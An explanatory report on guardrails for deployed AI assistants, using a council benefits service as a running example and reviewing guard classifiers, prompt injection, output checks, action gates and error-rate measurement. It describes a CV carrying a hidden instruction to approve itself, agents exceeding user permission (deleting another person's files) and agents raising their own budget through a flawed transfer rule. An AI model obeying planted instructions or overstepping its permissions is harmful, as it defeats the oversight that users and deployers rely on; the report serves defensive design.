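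Researchers are also training guard models to follow the policy more closely. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trains its model on altered versions of policies and behaviour so that it learns that the same action can be acceptable under one policy and a violation under another. The distinction between the two types of classifier is fading as well. *SingGuard* (2026) presents a guardrail with a built-in list of more than 80 types of risk, which a deployer can use unchanged, narrow, extend or replace with its own rules.

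### Allowing some subjects or forbidding others

Many deployers want to keep an assistant on topic as well as prevent harm. They can use an allowlist, which accepts only questions on listed subjects, or a denylist, which rejects only questions on listed subjects. The choice matters most for questions that nobody foresaw, because an allowlist rejects them and a denylist lets them through.

Suppose the council could either allow only questions about housing support, council tax reductions and free school meals, or forbid questions about immigration, medical advice and party politics. A claimant writes, "My landlord says he'll change the locks on Friday because my housing payment is late. Can he do that?" Eviction is on neither list. Under the allowlist, the system rejects the question, so the council avoids giving bad legal advice, but the claimant still doesn't know whether the landlord can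 change the locks on Friday. Under the denylist, the question reaches the model, which has no council documents on eviction and answers from its training. The answer may be right, or it may describe the law of another country.

An allowlist is usually safer when a wrong answer would do more damage than no answer, provided the rejection tells people where else to go. It can also be easier to build, because the council has plenty of real benefits questions but could never collect examples of everything else people might ask. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) proposes a filter that learns only from questions within the permitted subject and rejects those that look different. It warns that wrongful rejections may fall unevenly on certain topics or groups of users. Claimants writing in a second language could be one such group, so the council would need to include their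 messages in the examples it uses to set the rejection threshold.

Alternatively, the deployer can list the permitted subjects in the system prompt and rely on the model to refuse the rest. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with 21 single-purpose assistants in English, Chinese and Hindi. Refusal rates for plainly off-topic questions varied widely between models, and for some models between languages too. A deployer that changes its model should therefore retest its subject limits, even if the prompt stays the same.

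A question router lets a deployer do more than accept or reject questions. It sorts them into groups, and the deployer decides how to handle each group. *chATLAS* (2026) describes a router in an assistant for ATLAS, a particle-physics experiment at CERN. A small language model reads each question before any document search. Physics questions continue to the main model. Questions about who holds a particular post get a fixed reply that points to the official appointments database, because old documents might name the wrong person. Off-topic questions get a short explanation of what the assistant covers, and unclear ones get a request for more detail.

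With a router, the council could answer the question about the locks with a reply written by its housing officers that includes an emergency phone number. Staff can check a fixed reply in advance, which they cannot do with an answer that a model generates. But the router can put a question in the wrong group, and a message about both eviction and school meals belongs in two groups.

The deployer also has to decide what happens when the router breaks down. The chATLAS developers designed theirs to fail open, so questions still go to the main model. This keeps the service running and seems sensible for physicists searching technical documents. A council might prefer its router to fail closed for questions about violence or eviction, and show a phone number until the fault is fixed.

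### Why a system prompt cannot enforce a rule

A system prompt is the easiest restriction to write and is often useful. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested chatbots in mental health conversations with and without a prompt about the needs of teenage users. With the prompt, Claude Opus 5.5's failures on acute harm and safeguarding fell from 26.5% of ratings to 10.5%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved much less, from 31.4% to 27.2%. A deployer that knows a user's age can therefore use it to reduce such failures, though the size of the reduction varies greatly by model.

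Even the better result includes failures, because the system prompt is only more text in the model's input. It has no equivalent of the code that makes a login page refuse entry without a valid password. Training makes the model likely to follow the deployer's instructions, but the model generates each word from all the preceding text, including the user's message, and nothing stops it from generating a forbidden answer. FINOS therefore advises that system prompts are "generally not a robust security control".

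In *Compass*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep to lists of permitted and forbidden subjects. They put the lists in system prompts for eight invented organisations, including a city government. Seven models from 2025 or earlier properly answered at least 97% of plain permitted requests, but properly refused only 13% to 40% of plain forbidden ones. When the leading commercial models failed on less direct requests, they most often said they were refusing and then gave the forbidden content.

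The researchers then tried three remedies. One was a firmer instruction to refuse, another was a set of worked examples in the prompt, and the last was a separate filter in which a small model applied the same rules before the request reached the chatbot. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4:

| Restriction | Plain permitted requests answered | Permitted requests that look forbidden answered | Plain forbidden requests refused | Indirect forbidden requests refused |
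|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 98.0% | 92.8% | 22.1% | 20.5% |
| Firmer instruction | 99.0% | 92.3% | 23.1% | 19.8% |
| Worked examples | 98.1% | 87.2% | 28.0% | 33.9% |
| Separate input filter | 93.3% | 36.9% | 96.5% | 60.6% |

The filter enforced the rules far better because it blocked the requests it classified as forbidden. It also blocked many people with legitimate needs. One permitted request in the test came from someone whose colleague had collapsed with chest pain, asking for a hospital's emergency number and the right entrance for the ambulance. This resembles a request for a diagnosis, which the hospital's rules forbid. An impact assessment that counted only forbidden requests would overrate the filter because it would leave out the permitted requests that were blocked.

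Newer models seem to follow single rules much better. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models the rules of 30 invented companies in their system prompts. The test mixed permissions, prohibitions and other duties, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier one. Five models, including GPT-5.5, handled between 2.4% and 4.2% of requests wrongly when only one rule applied, and between 15.9% and 49.3% when several applied. The true figures are probably higher, because the automated judge missed about 30% of the errors that people found in a sample.

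Requests that involve more than one rule are common, making up 47.6% of 1,000 real cases from chatbots in use. A claimant might ask the council how to backdate a claim and what her former partner has declared. The assistant should answer the first part and decline the second, but models often managed only one of the two. Most models did worst on rules that required a step before an answer, such as confirming someone's identity before discussing their account. Liu and colleagues also asked three American city chatbots, in Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, 30 questions each and judged 44 of the 90 answers wrong. They chose questions that combined rules, so this result doesn't measure the error rate for residents' everyday questions.

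System prompts may also make the model less accurate. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. The two best, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored only 36.2% on its overall measure of following system instructions. Adding the instructions also cut Claude's accuracy on the underlying tasks from 83.1 to 52.4. The council should therefore keep its prompt short and use code for any rule that code can apply. For example, if the assistant must check identity before discussing a case, the software can withhold the case file until the check is complete.

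### Documents and uploaded files

With a limit on retrieval, the search program receives the claimant's question and her permissions, and returns only documents she is entitled to see. For the public assistant, the council could keep case notes and staff guidance out of the collection. This is one of the firmest restrictions available, because the model cannot quote from a document it never receives.

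A retrieval limit depends on good preparation of the documents. Many retrieval systems convert documents into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so that the search can find related passages. FINOS warns that these numbers are difficult to inspect and that detailed access controls are difficult to add afterwards, so it recommends removing sensitive material before the conversion. If an outside company converts the documents, the council has to remove that material before sending them. A retrieval limit will also fail if someone files a confidential document in the public collection or forgets to remove last year's housing rates.

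Permitted documents can still contain text that changes what the model does. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV telling the system to approve the application, and the model may follow it. Planting instructions in material that a model will later read is called indirect prompt injection. It works because the model receives the deployer's instructions and the document as one run of text, with no enforced boundary between them.

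Checking the user's message does not help here, because the text arrives by another route. The chATLAS router, for example, runs before the search, so retrieved documents cannot influence its decision, but it also cannot check them. The council would need to check each retrieved passage before adding it to the prompt. It would also need to check each document that a claimant uploads, such as a tenancy agreement or payslip, because even an honest claimant may upload a letter that someone else wrote.

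These checks reduce the risk but don't remove it. David C is wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and of filters that search for known phrases, since there are endless ways to word an instruction. Clearly marking which text is data makes an attack harder, but he doubts that developers will ever fully solve the problem.

David C therefore recommends limiting what the system can do after reading untrusted text. When a model processes material from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. For example, after the council's assistant reads a letter from a landlord, it should not be able to change the claimant's payment details, because the landlord could not change them.

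## Checking what comes out, and what the system does

Input restrictions can't stop a model from giving a wrong answer to an honest question, so deployers also check its answers and use action gates to control what it does through other software. Code can enforce some rules about actions without error, but checks on what an answer means are much less reliable.

### Format, personal data and harmful content

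The simplest output checks cover format. Ordinary code can confirm that an answer contains the fields another program expects, and the system can prompt the model again if one is missing. FINOS also recommends checking for answers that are far too long or in an unexpected language, because either can mean that someone has manipulated the model. If the language is unexpected, it makes more sense to block the answer and examine the log than to try again, although the council would have to allow for claimants who write in Polish.

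A second check scans the output for personal data. It can use the same patterns as an input check, but the data may now come from a retrieved document or from the model's training. Masking is enough for a stray phone number. If the answer describes another person's claim, the council should block the whole answer and alert staff, because the system has probably retrieved the wrong file.

A guard classifier checks for harmful content by scoring the answer together with the question. "Two or three at a time is fine" is harmless after a question about uploading payslips but dangerous after one about sleeping tablets. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a method in which a model reads the whole conversation against a written policy and labels intent and content separately. The method flags the conversation if either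 label is positive. An output check may need to keep the two labels separate, because if a claimant asks how to hide income and the assistant declines, the intent breaks the rules but the answer is fine to show. When the answer is harmful, the system normally blocks it and shows a fixed reply.

### Comparing an answer with its sources

None of these checks would catch a false statement about housing support that is polite and well-formed. To catch one, the system has to compare the answer with its source documents.

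Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested one way to do this. A detector first picks out suspect answers. Software splits each answer into single factual claims, and a language model judges whether the source supports each claim. The system calculates a score from the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No", as OpenGuardrails does for "safe" and "unsafe".

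The system repairs claims that score below 0.5. The simplest repair deletes the claim. Another replaces it with the closest passage from the source, and a third has a model rewrite it. In one example, an answer included the date of a woman's arrest and the 15 years in prison she could face, but only the 15 years appeared in the source. Deletion removed both details, while the other repairs kept the supported one.

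The team applied the repairs to 916 answers that the detector had flagged. Three language models then judged whether each answer still contained unsupported content. The last three columns show how many percentage points the share of answers with unsupported content fell.

| Repair | Text kept | Qwen as judge | Llama as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the claim | 64.3% | 39.2 | 26.1 | 4.3 |
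| Rewrite the claim | 80.1% | 28.4 | 20.9 | 1.5 |

Deletion removed the most unsupported content, but it also cut more than a third of the text. The process also damaged good answers. Where the researchers could compare the results with human annotations, the model had caught 86% of the unsupported claims, but 60% of the claims it flagged were sound. The system edited 83.5% of the answers that the detector had flagged by mistake. In an answer about benefits, it could delete the exception that applies to the claimant, which would make a correct answer wrong.

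Blocking every unsupported answer can do even more harm. *PageRecall* (2026) tested a system that answers questions from research papers and cites a page for each answer. The cited text supported 25 of 41 multiple-choice answers, and 22 of those were correct. Of the 16 unsupported answers, 15 were also correct, presumably because the model already knew the material. Withholding all 16 would have cut accuracy from 90.2% to 53.7%. The council has more reason to distrust unsupported answers, since a model may have learned benefit rules from another country or an earlier year.

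A supported answer can also be false. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) points out that such a check measures agreement with the source, so a sentence that repeats a wrong passage will pass. If last year's housing rates are still in the collection, an answer that quotes them will pass. The paper recommends showing flagged sentences to a person instead of filtering them silently. The council could send uncertain answers to a benefits officer along with the source passage, but the claimant would have to wait.

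### Review by a second model

A second model can review a draft for problems that are hard to capture as a pattern or a single claim, such as a misleading tone or advice beyond the service's remit. This requires more computing for every answer, and reviewing models differ in their verdicts. In Mulakkayala and colleagues' experiment, Qwen flagged unsupported content in 65.2% of the answers after the rewriting step, and Gemma flagged it in 97.7% of the same answers. A reviewing model may also share the weaknesses of the model it reviews. The team added Llama and Gemma as judges because the first judge was from the same family as the model that had checked the claims. The council would need to compare any reviewing model's verdicts with those of its own officers.

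When a draft fails review, the system can ask for another, so the claimant still gets an answer. But the reviewer might miss an error in each new draft. Suppose the model gets a certain question wrong every time, and the reviewer independently catches three quarters of the wrong drafts. If the system stops after one draft, a wrong answer reaches the claimant 25% of the time. If it allows two more attempts, this rises to 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. The council should therefore limit the number of attempts and, if the last one fails, show a fixed reply or pass the question to a person.

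### Answers that appear word by word

Most chatbots stream their answers, which means they display the text while the model is still writing it. People like the quick response, but a full check needs the whole answer. For example, "You would lose your housing support" may be badly wrong on its own but correct when followed by "if your savings went over the limit".

*Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes two ways to scan an answer as it is sent to the user. By default, the system holds back each piece until the guardrail has scanned it, which adds a delay. In the other mode, users get each piece immediately while the scan runs in the background, so the guardrail can block only the pieces that come after it detects a problem. This mode also cannot mask personal data. The default interval between checks is 50 characters, or about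 eight words, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026).

Some systems remove text from the screen after detecting a problem, but the user may already have read it. FINOS advises deployers to judge that brief exposure by how sensitive the information is and who uses the service.

Guard classifiers can also work at different intervals. One version of Qwen3Guard scores every token as it appears, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, argue that single tokens carry too little meaning for a stable judgement. Their classifier checks one sentence while the model writes the next, and the user sees only checked sentences. These are the results on WildGuardTest, one of their five test sets:

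| Guard classifier | Designed to check | Unsafe answers caught within two sentences | Safe answers flagged at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard Stream | Each token | 52.8% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3Guard Gen | The whole answer | 71.5% | 7.9% |
| SentGuard | Each sentence | 88.7% | 4.5% |

SentGuard's lead was much smaller on some of the other sets, and it flagged 15.2% of safe answers on one of them. Repeated checks increase false alarms because a single "unsafe" verdict on any part stops the answer. On the team's own test set, the whole-answer version of Qwen3Guard flagged 45.4% of safe answers at some point.

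*Predict, Don't React* (2026) introduces StreamGuard, which estimates from a partial answer how harmful the rest is likely to be. It can stop an answer before the harmful part appears, but it will also stop some answers that would have been harmless.

All these classifiers look for harmful content, and none checks whether a benefit rate is right. Since the council's answers are short, it would do better to hold each one until every check has finished instead of streaming it.

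### Gates on actions

When a model uses a tool, it writes a request with the tool's name and details such as a payment of £80 to a named person. Other software carries out the request, so the deployer can place a gate between the model and that software. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys designs for these gates. Some examine each request on its own, for example by checking that the payee is on an approved list. Others keep a history of requests, so they can stop an assistant from emailing an outside address after it has read a confidential file. Some also look up the account or file that a request would actually affect.

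A spending cap suits this kind of control very well. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses the example of an assistant that sends emails and payments. If s is the amount already paid to someone today, v is the proposed payment and c is the daily cap, the gate allows the payment only when

s + v ≤ c

If the cap is £500 and £420 has already been paid, the gate allows a payment of £80 and blocks one of £100. It only has to look up past payments, add the new one and compare the total with the cap, and the assistant's reasons for the payment make no difference. A rule that the assistant must not send anything after the user withdraws permission works the same way.

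Ray's third rule forbids sending personal data to unapproved recipients. Code can check the recipient's address exactly, but a fallible judge has to decide whether the text contains personal data. "No bad advice" is harder to check, because the judge would need to know the benefit rules, the claimant's circumstances and how the claimant will interpret the answer.

Ray measured the drawbacks of relying on such judges. In one test, 23 models scored 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attacks. When Ray set the threshold for one of the models, Gemma-2-9B, to miss no more than 10% of the attacks, the model missed 1% but blocked 78% of the legitimate instructions. The method for setting the threshold has to be cautious with only 35 attacks, so the false-block rate might be lower with more data. Ray also reran an agent (a system that takes a series of actions by itself) with a gate that blocked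 78% of its requests. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but the agent completed 18% of its tasks instead of 25%. A few attacks succeeded only when the gate was on, since an agent may try something different after a block.

### What an exact gate depends on

An exact rule still needs correct code to enforce it. Concordat, a system for running agents, lets one agent transfer part of its budget to another. *Concordat* (2026) reports that an early version accepted negative transfers, which let an agent increase its own budget. That version also let agents keep running after their dollar budget had run out. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports a defect in its own software for limiting agents' spending, even though everything an operator could inspect looked correct. It suggests asking which test would fail if someone deleted the enforcement code.

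The gate also has to cover every route to the action. In *TrustBound*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) proved what a payment service needs to account for every payment and rule out any others. If a second password or a member of staff can make payments outside the service, its records cannot show them.

Pausing an agent may not stop a payment it has already requested. In Nandi and colleagues' example, a travel company's agent requests a $200 hotel payment and gets no reply, so the company pauses the agent. The payment may already have gone through, or it may still go through minutes later. Their method records each payment before authorising it, stops new authorisations, and then settles every payment still outstanding. A spending cap should also count pending payments. Otherwise the gate could approve a new payment that takes spending over the cap once an earlier one goes through.

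The cost of running the model is a partial exception. *Agent Contracts* (2026) notes that software gets a call's token count only after the call ends. The software can stop the next call once the total passes a limit, but one long answer may already have exceeded it.

*AI-GRACE* (2026) describes a bank that shows the customer the exact payee, amount, currency and date on the approval screen for any payment that needs human approval. The payment service checks those details again before sending the money, and any change requires a new approval. This prevents an agent from getting approval for one payment and making another, but the customer can still approve a bad payment.

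### Gates that have to interpret permission

Agents that write and run code can take too many kinds of action for a simple list of limits to cover, so some gates use a model to judge whether the user would permit each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate with two stages, a fast classifier that errs towards blocking and a slower one that reasons about the actions the first one flags. Both see the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade them to allow an action. The second stage cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, but it raised misses from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as permission.

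After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system refers the decision to a person. But people are unreliable reviewers when they see many requests. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine ones. They stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the automated gate stopped 89%. After 50 or more earlier prompts, the testers stopped about 5%. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk, so the gap may be smaller at work. The decline with repetition is still a good reason for the council to save human approval for the few actions that matter most.

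Less obvious overreach is much harder for these gates to catch. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the gates in three coding tools, including Claude Code. The gates approved 54% to 93% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files, and a gate let it delete files that belonged to someone else. The request did not state the rule against this. The same was true for 132 of the 143 actions that went too far, so the gates often had no rule to apply. When the researchers added the missing rules and submitted the same actions again, the share of excessive actions the gates approved fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false blocks fell too. Using a stronger model did not reliably help.

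The wording of the rules also matters. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) gave 23 models one-sentence rules, then added examples of what each rule did and did not cover. With the examples, one model detected 98.2% of hazards, up from 89.3%, and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions, down from 30.6%. Beno works for a company that sells such a gate, and other AI models wrote and labelled the test actions. Still, both studies suggest that a deployer should write out its permissions in detail before paying for a larger model.

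### Why no guard is perfect for every rule

Better rules and models reduce these errors, but for some rules no amount of engineering can remove them all. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) treat a rule as a fixed set of forbidden texts, and a guard as a program that always finishes and either blocks or passes each text. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden text and no others. Assuming that the model could produce any finite text, they proved that a perfect guard exists if and only if the rule is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine, for every text, whether the rule forbids it.

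If an algorithm can decide whether the rule forbids any given text, the guard can run it. Conversely, if a perfect guard exists, a program can use it to decide whether the rule forbids any given text. The program searches through prompts and the model's random choices until it finds a combination that produces the text. The search must end, because the model can produce every text. The program then gives the prompt and the text to the guard, and the guard's output shows whether the rule forbids the text.

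An algorithm can always tell whether a text contains a listed phrase, but no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it would ever take a harmful action. This follows from Alan Turing's proof in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Someone could write a program that runs another program and deletes a file if that one stops. A guard that blocked all harmful programs and no others could therefore be used to determine whether any program stops, which is impossible. For any undecidable rule like this, every guard makes mistakes on infinitely many texts, and a guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

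"No bad advice" has no exact meaning until someone defines it, so the theorem does not prove that it is undecidable. A narrow definition could be decidable. For example, the council could require every weekly rate in an answer to match an official table, and code could check this if the answer put the rate in a fixed field. But advice that obeyed this rule could still be bad, such as when it quoted the right rate to someone who does not qualify.

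Real assistants also have a maximum answer length, so they can produce only a finite number of answers. A perfect guard is therefore possible in principle, because it could check each answer against a complete list of forbidden ones. But nobody could write that list, since there are more than 10¹⁴⁷ possible answers of just 100 characters from a 30-character alphabet. A shorter program might do the same job, but there is no general method for finding one when the rule is undecidable.

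The theorem also does not set a minimum error rate in practice, because the infinitely many mistakes could all involve texts that nobody will ever see. Amer and colleagues show that for any rule and any fixed pattern of use, some guard catches every forbidden answer and wrongly blocks as small a share of answers as one likes. This guard passes a finite list of common permitted answers and blocks everything else. The proof does not show how to build it, so a deployer has to measure the error rate of the guard it has.

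A low average error rate may not protect against a determined attacker. Suppose one use in 1,000 is an attack, half of the attacks succeed, and each success costs at least £2,000. The expected loss is then at least £1 per use (0.001 × 0.5 × £2,000), however well the guard handles all other uses.

Actions are different because a monitor can wait until the harmful step is about to happen, so it doesn't have to predict what a program will do. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a rule perfectly if the rule names the forbidden actions and the monitor can see and stop every action. Their result doesn't help when the harm lies in the content of a message, since the monitor would have to judge the text before allowing the "send" action. Ray identifies another limit. No gate can guarantee that a confirmation will eventually follow every payment, because it cannot take back a payment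 already sent.

Amer and colleagues conclude that a rule about meaning should state how much error its owner will tolerate. It should say which errors count, at what rate, in what use and against what kind of attacker, and who reviews the mistakes. This is their recommendation and not part of the proof, but it gives a deployer something to test. The council's rules might look like this:

| Aim | What the check has to establish | A rule the council could test |
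|---|---|---|
| Limit payments | Amounts paid, pending and proposed | Never more than £500 per claimant per day |
| Respect a withdrawal of permission | The recorded time of withdrawal | No message after that time |
| Avoid wrong advice | The benefit rules, the claimant's circumstances and the meaning of the answer | In ordinary benefits questions, at most 5 wrong statements about entitlement reach claimants per 1,000 answers, and the system withholds at most 20 of every 1,000 correct answers |

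The council would need a separate limit for people who try to trick the assistant, and a named team to review errors of both kinds. It could also add an exact rule where wrong advice would do the most damage. If the assistant has no tool for closing a claim, it may still wrongly tell someone that their support has ended, but it cannot end that support itself.

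## Measuring how often a guardrail is wrong

The council can only hold a guardrail to limits on misses and false blocks if it can measure both. It needs a set of messages that people have already labelled as permitted or forbidden under its policy. It then runs the guardrail on them and counts four outcomes:

| | Guardrail blocks | Guardrail passes |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden message | Correct block (a) | Miss (b) |
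| Permitted message | False block (c) | Correct pass (d) |

Three measures come from these counts:

miss rate = b / (a + b)

false-block rate = c / (c + d)

precision = a / (a + c)

The miss rate is the share of forbidden messages that get through, and the false-block rate is the share of permitted messages that the guardrail stops. Precision is the share of blocked messages that are forbidden. Researchers often report recall, which is 1 minus the miss rate, and call the false-block rate the false-positive rate.

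### Moving the threshold

Raising a guard classifier's threshold cannot add blocks, so false blocks fall or stay the same, and misses rise or stay the same.

The developers of a Polish guard classifier accepted more missed harmful prompts in exchange for fewer false alarms after finding that it overreacted to text about crime. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) attributes the whole difference between the classifier's first two versions to a corrected threshold. On 3,000 prompts from real users, the smaller model's precision rose from 67.27% to 77.65%. The published percentages work out to 74 correct flags and 36 false ones before the change, and 66 and 19 after it, so the correction removed 17 false flags and 8 correct ones. On a separate set of almost entirely harmful prompts, the miss rate rose from 29.8% to 44.3%.

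Raising a guardrail's threshold can make it miss more attacks without reducing how many harmless questions it blocks. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) tested Prompt Guard, a classifier that looks for attempts to override a model's instructions. It blocked no harmless questions at a threshold of either 0.05 or 0.99, but the share of attacks it missed rose from 40.65% at the lower threshold to 65.31% at the higher one. On the same data, NVIDIA's toolkit missed no attacks but blocked 16.22% of harmless questions, and a stricter setting changed neither figure.

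Deployers can choose a threshold in several ways. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two. The first minimizes the sum of the miss rate and the false-block rate. The second sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example, so the guard catches all of those examples, however many harmless messages it also blocks. Many researchers instead cap the false-block rate. With 1,000 permitted messages and a cap of 1%, the threshold goes near the tenth-highest score among those messages.

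When forbidden messages are rare, adding the two rates together gives a miss far more weight than a false block. If one message in 1,000 is forbidden, a percentage point on the miss rate is 10 messages in a million, and a percentage point on the false-block rate is 9,990. The sum gives both percentage points equal weight, so one miss counts as much as 999 false blocks. That might be reasonable for threats to someone's life, but hardly for swearing, so the council may want a different threshold for each category.

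None of these methods works well if the scores bunch together. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) examined a guard for text and images that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The guard gave 99.8% of items a score of almost exactly 0 or 1, which left no useful range for setting a threshold. With false blocks limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. Na tested only one guard of this kind and developed a faster rival to it.

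The council also cannot assume that a guard with a threshold of 0.9 will be right nine times in ten. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guards it tested, but their confidence scores were less reliable than a competitor's.

### When forbidden messages are rare

A guard with low error rates can still be wrong most of the times it blocks something. Suppose a service receives one million messages a month, of which 1,000 are forbidden, and its guard has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 2%. The guard blocks 900 of the forbidden messages and 19,980 of the 999,000 permitted ones, so only about 4% of its 20,880 blocks are correct.

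If π is the share of messages that are forbidden, m the miss rate and f the false-block rate, then

precision = π(1 − m) / (π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f)

The same guard gives very different results as π changes:

| Share of messages that are forbidden | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% |

If 1 in 1,000 requests should be blocked, the false-block rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.09% for half of the blocks to be right. All detectors of rare things have this problem. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of software that detects AI-generated images, calculated that if 1% of images were synthetic, 57% of one detector's alerts would be right. Only 13% of the alerts from a combination of detectors would be right, because its false-positive rate was 9.4 times higher.

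Whether 4% is acceptable depends on what happens once the guard is triggered. Adding a helpline number to 19,980 ordinary replies does little harm, but refusing to answer 19,980 people could do a lot. Reviewing every block for two minutes would take staff almost 700 hours a month.

Misses are much harder to notice. In the example, 100 of the 979,120 messages that pass are forbidden, or about one in 9,800. Someone who read 1,000 passed messages at random would probably find no forbidden ones. The council can therefore estimate its false-block rate from ordinary traffic, but it needs a separate collection of forbidden messages to estimate its miss rate.

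That collection has to stay separate in the results too, because a test with too many forbidden items can flatter a poor guard. Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested their Polish guard classifier on a set in which 97% of the texts concerned crime. They point out that a program that labelled every text only as crime would score 0.910 out of 1. When they set their classifier's thresholds on the same kind of data, it flagged every safe text as crime. Resetting the thresholds on a balanced mixture made the classifier usable, but it then caught fewer of the harmful prompts in the difficult set.

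### How much a clean test proves

The council might run 300 forbidden messages through its guard and find that it catches them all. This does not show that the miss rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of no misses in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

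p ≈ 3/n

If the guardrail misses nothing in 300 tests, the council can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. If it misses nothing in 30, the council can only say that the rate is below about 10%. The same rule applies to false blocks, so the council would need more than 3,300 permitted messages without a false block to show that the rate is below the 0.09% in the earlier example.

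A test that finds errors also gives only a range for the true error rate. If a guard misses 10 of 100 forbidden messages, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 5% to 18%. If it misses 100 of 1,000, the range narrows to between 8% and 12%.

These calculations apply only to messages like those in the test, and only if the test messages are independent of one another. The council would learn little more from testing three hundred rewordings of ten complaints than from testing the ten complaints alone.

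*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) shows that a guard with no false blocks in one sample can have many in another. The guard flags email replies that copy heavily from earlier messages. For each of two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, Xiao took 192 legitimate replies and set the threshold so that the guard would flag at most three. It flagged none, so the 3/n rule would have put the false-block rate below 1.6%. But on 192 new legitimate replies from each model, the guard flagged 15 of Luna's (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%).

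The rule did not apply here, for two reasons. Xiao had chosen the threshold using the same replies, so they were no longer an independent test of it. Those replies also came from only 24 request templates, and the new replies used different templates and differently formatted source emails. The higher threshold also cut the number of harmful Luna replies that the guard caught from 11 of 19 to 1.

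Xiao also found errors in how the guard's developers calculated its published rates. Their code estimated the rates from nearby points on a curve instead of counting what the guard did at the chosen threshold. Each of the 21 versions of the guard had at least one wrong rate. For one version, the published false-positive rate was 50.0%, but a direct count gave 23 of 1,500, or 1.5%. A deployer should therefore ask a supplier for the counts as well as the percentages.

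### Eighteen guards on one test

Guards give very different results on the same material. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 18 of them on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The unsafe prompts, 57% of the total, came from an existing safety test, and the safe ones came from real conversations with chatbots. Four small models answered the prompts, producing 5,000 usable sets of prompt, reasoning and answer. Three larger models labelled each part as safe or unsafe by majority vote, and people relabelled the items for which the models could not quote any evidence.

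These are the F1 scores of seven of the guards, in per cent, with the error that each made more often:

| Guard model | Prompts | Answers | More frequent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2 | 84.2 | Balanced on prompts |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3 | 86.1 | Fairly balanced on answers |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 87.0 | 81.4 | Misses |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4 | 69.9 | Misses |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.5 | 62.9 | Misses |
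| ShieldGemma 9B | 60.5 | 57.9 | False blocks |
| Llama Guard 1 7B | 39.9 | 34.7 | Misses |

Most of the guards did better on prompts than on answers, and worst on the reasoning that some models write before they answer. A good score as an input filter is therefore weak evidence that a guard will work as an output filter.

PolyGuard had the best balance on prompts, missing 9.58% of the unsafe ones and blocking 9.11% of the safe ones. About 92% of the prompts it blocked in the test were unsafe. With the same error rates in a service where one message in 1,000 is unsafe, only about 1% of the messages it blocked would be unsafe. YuFeng-XGuard missed 10.60% of unsafe answers and blocked 14.76% of safe ones.

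Some errors would matter to a council or a bank. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard treated a harmless question about investment products as a request for unqualified financial advice. The four guards that could classify the type of risk in a prompt often got it wrong, and the best scored only 62.3%. A service that shows different helplines for self-harm and domestic violence would need to test this classification separately.

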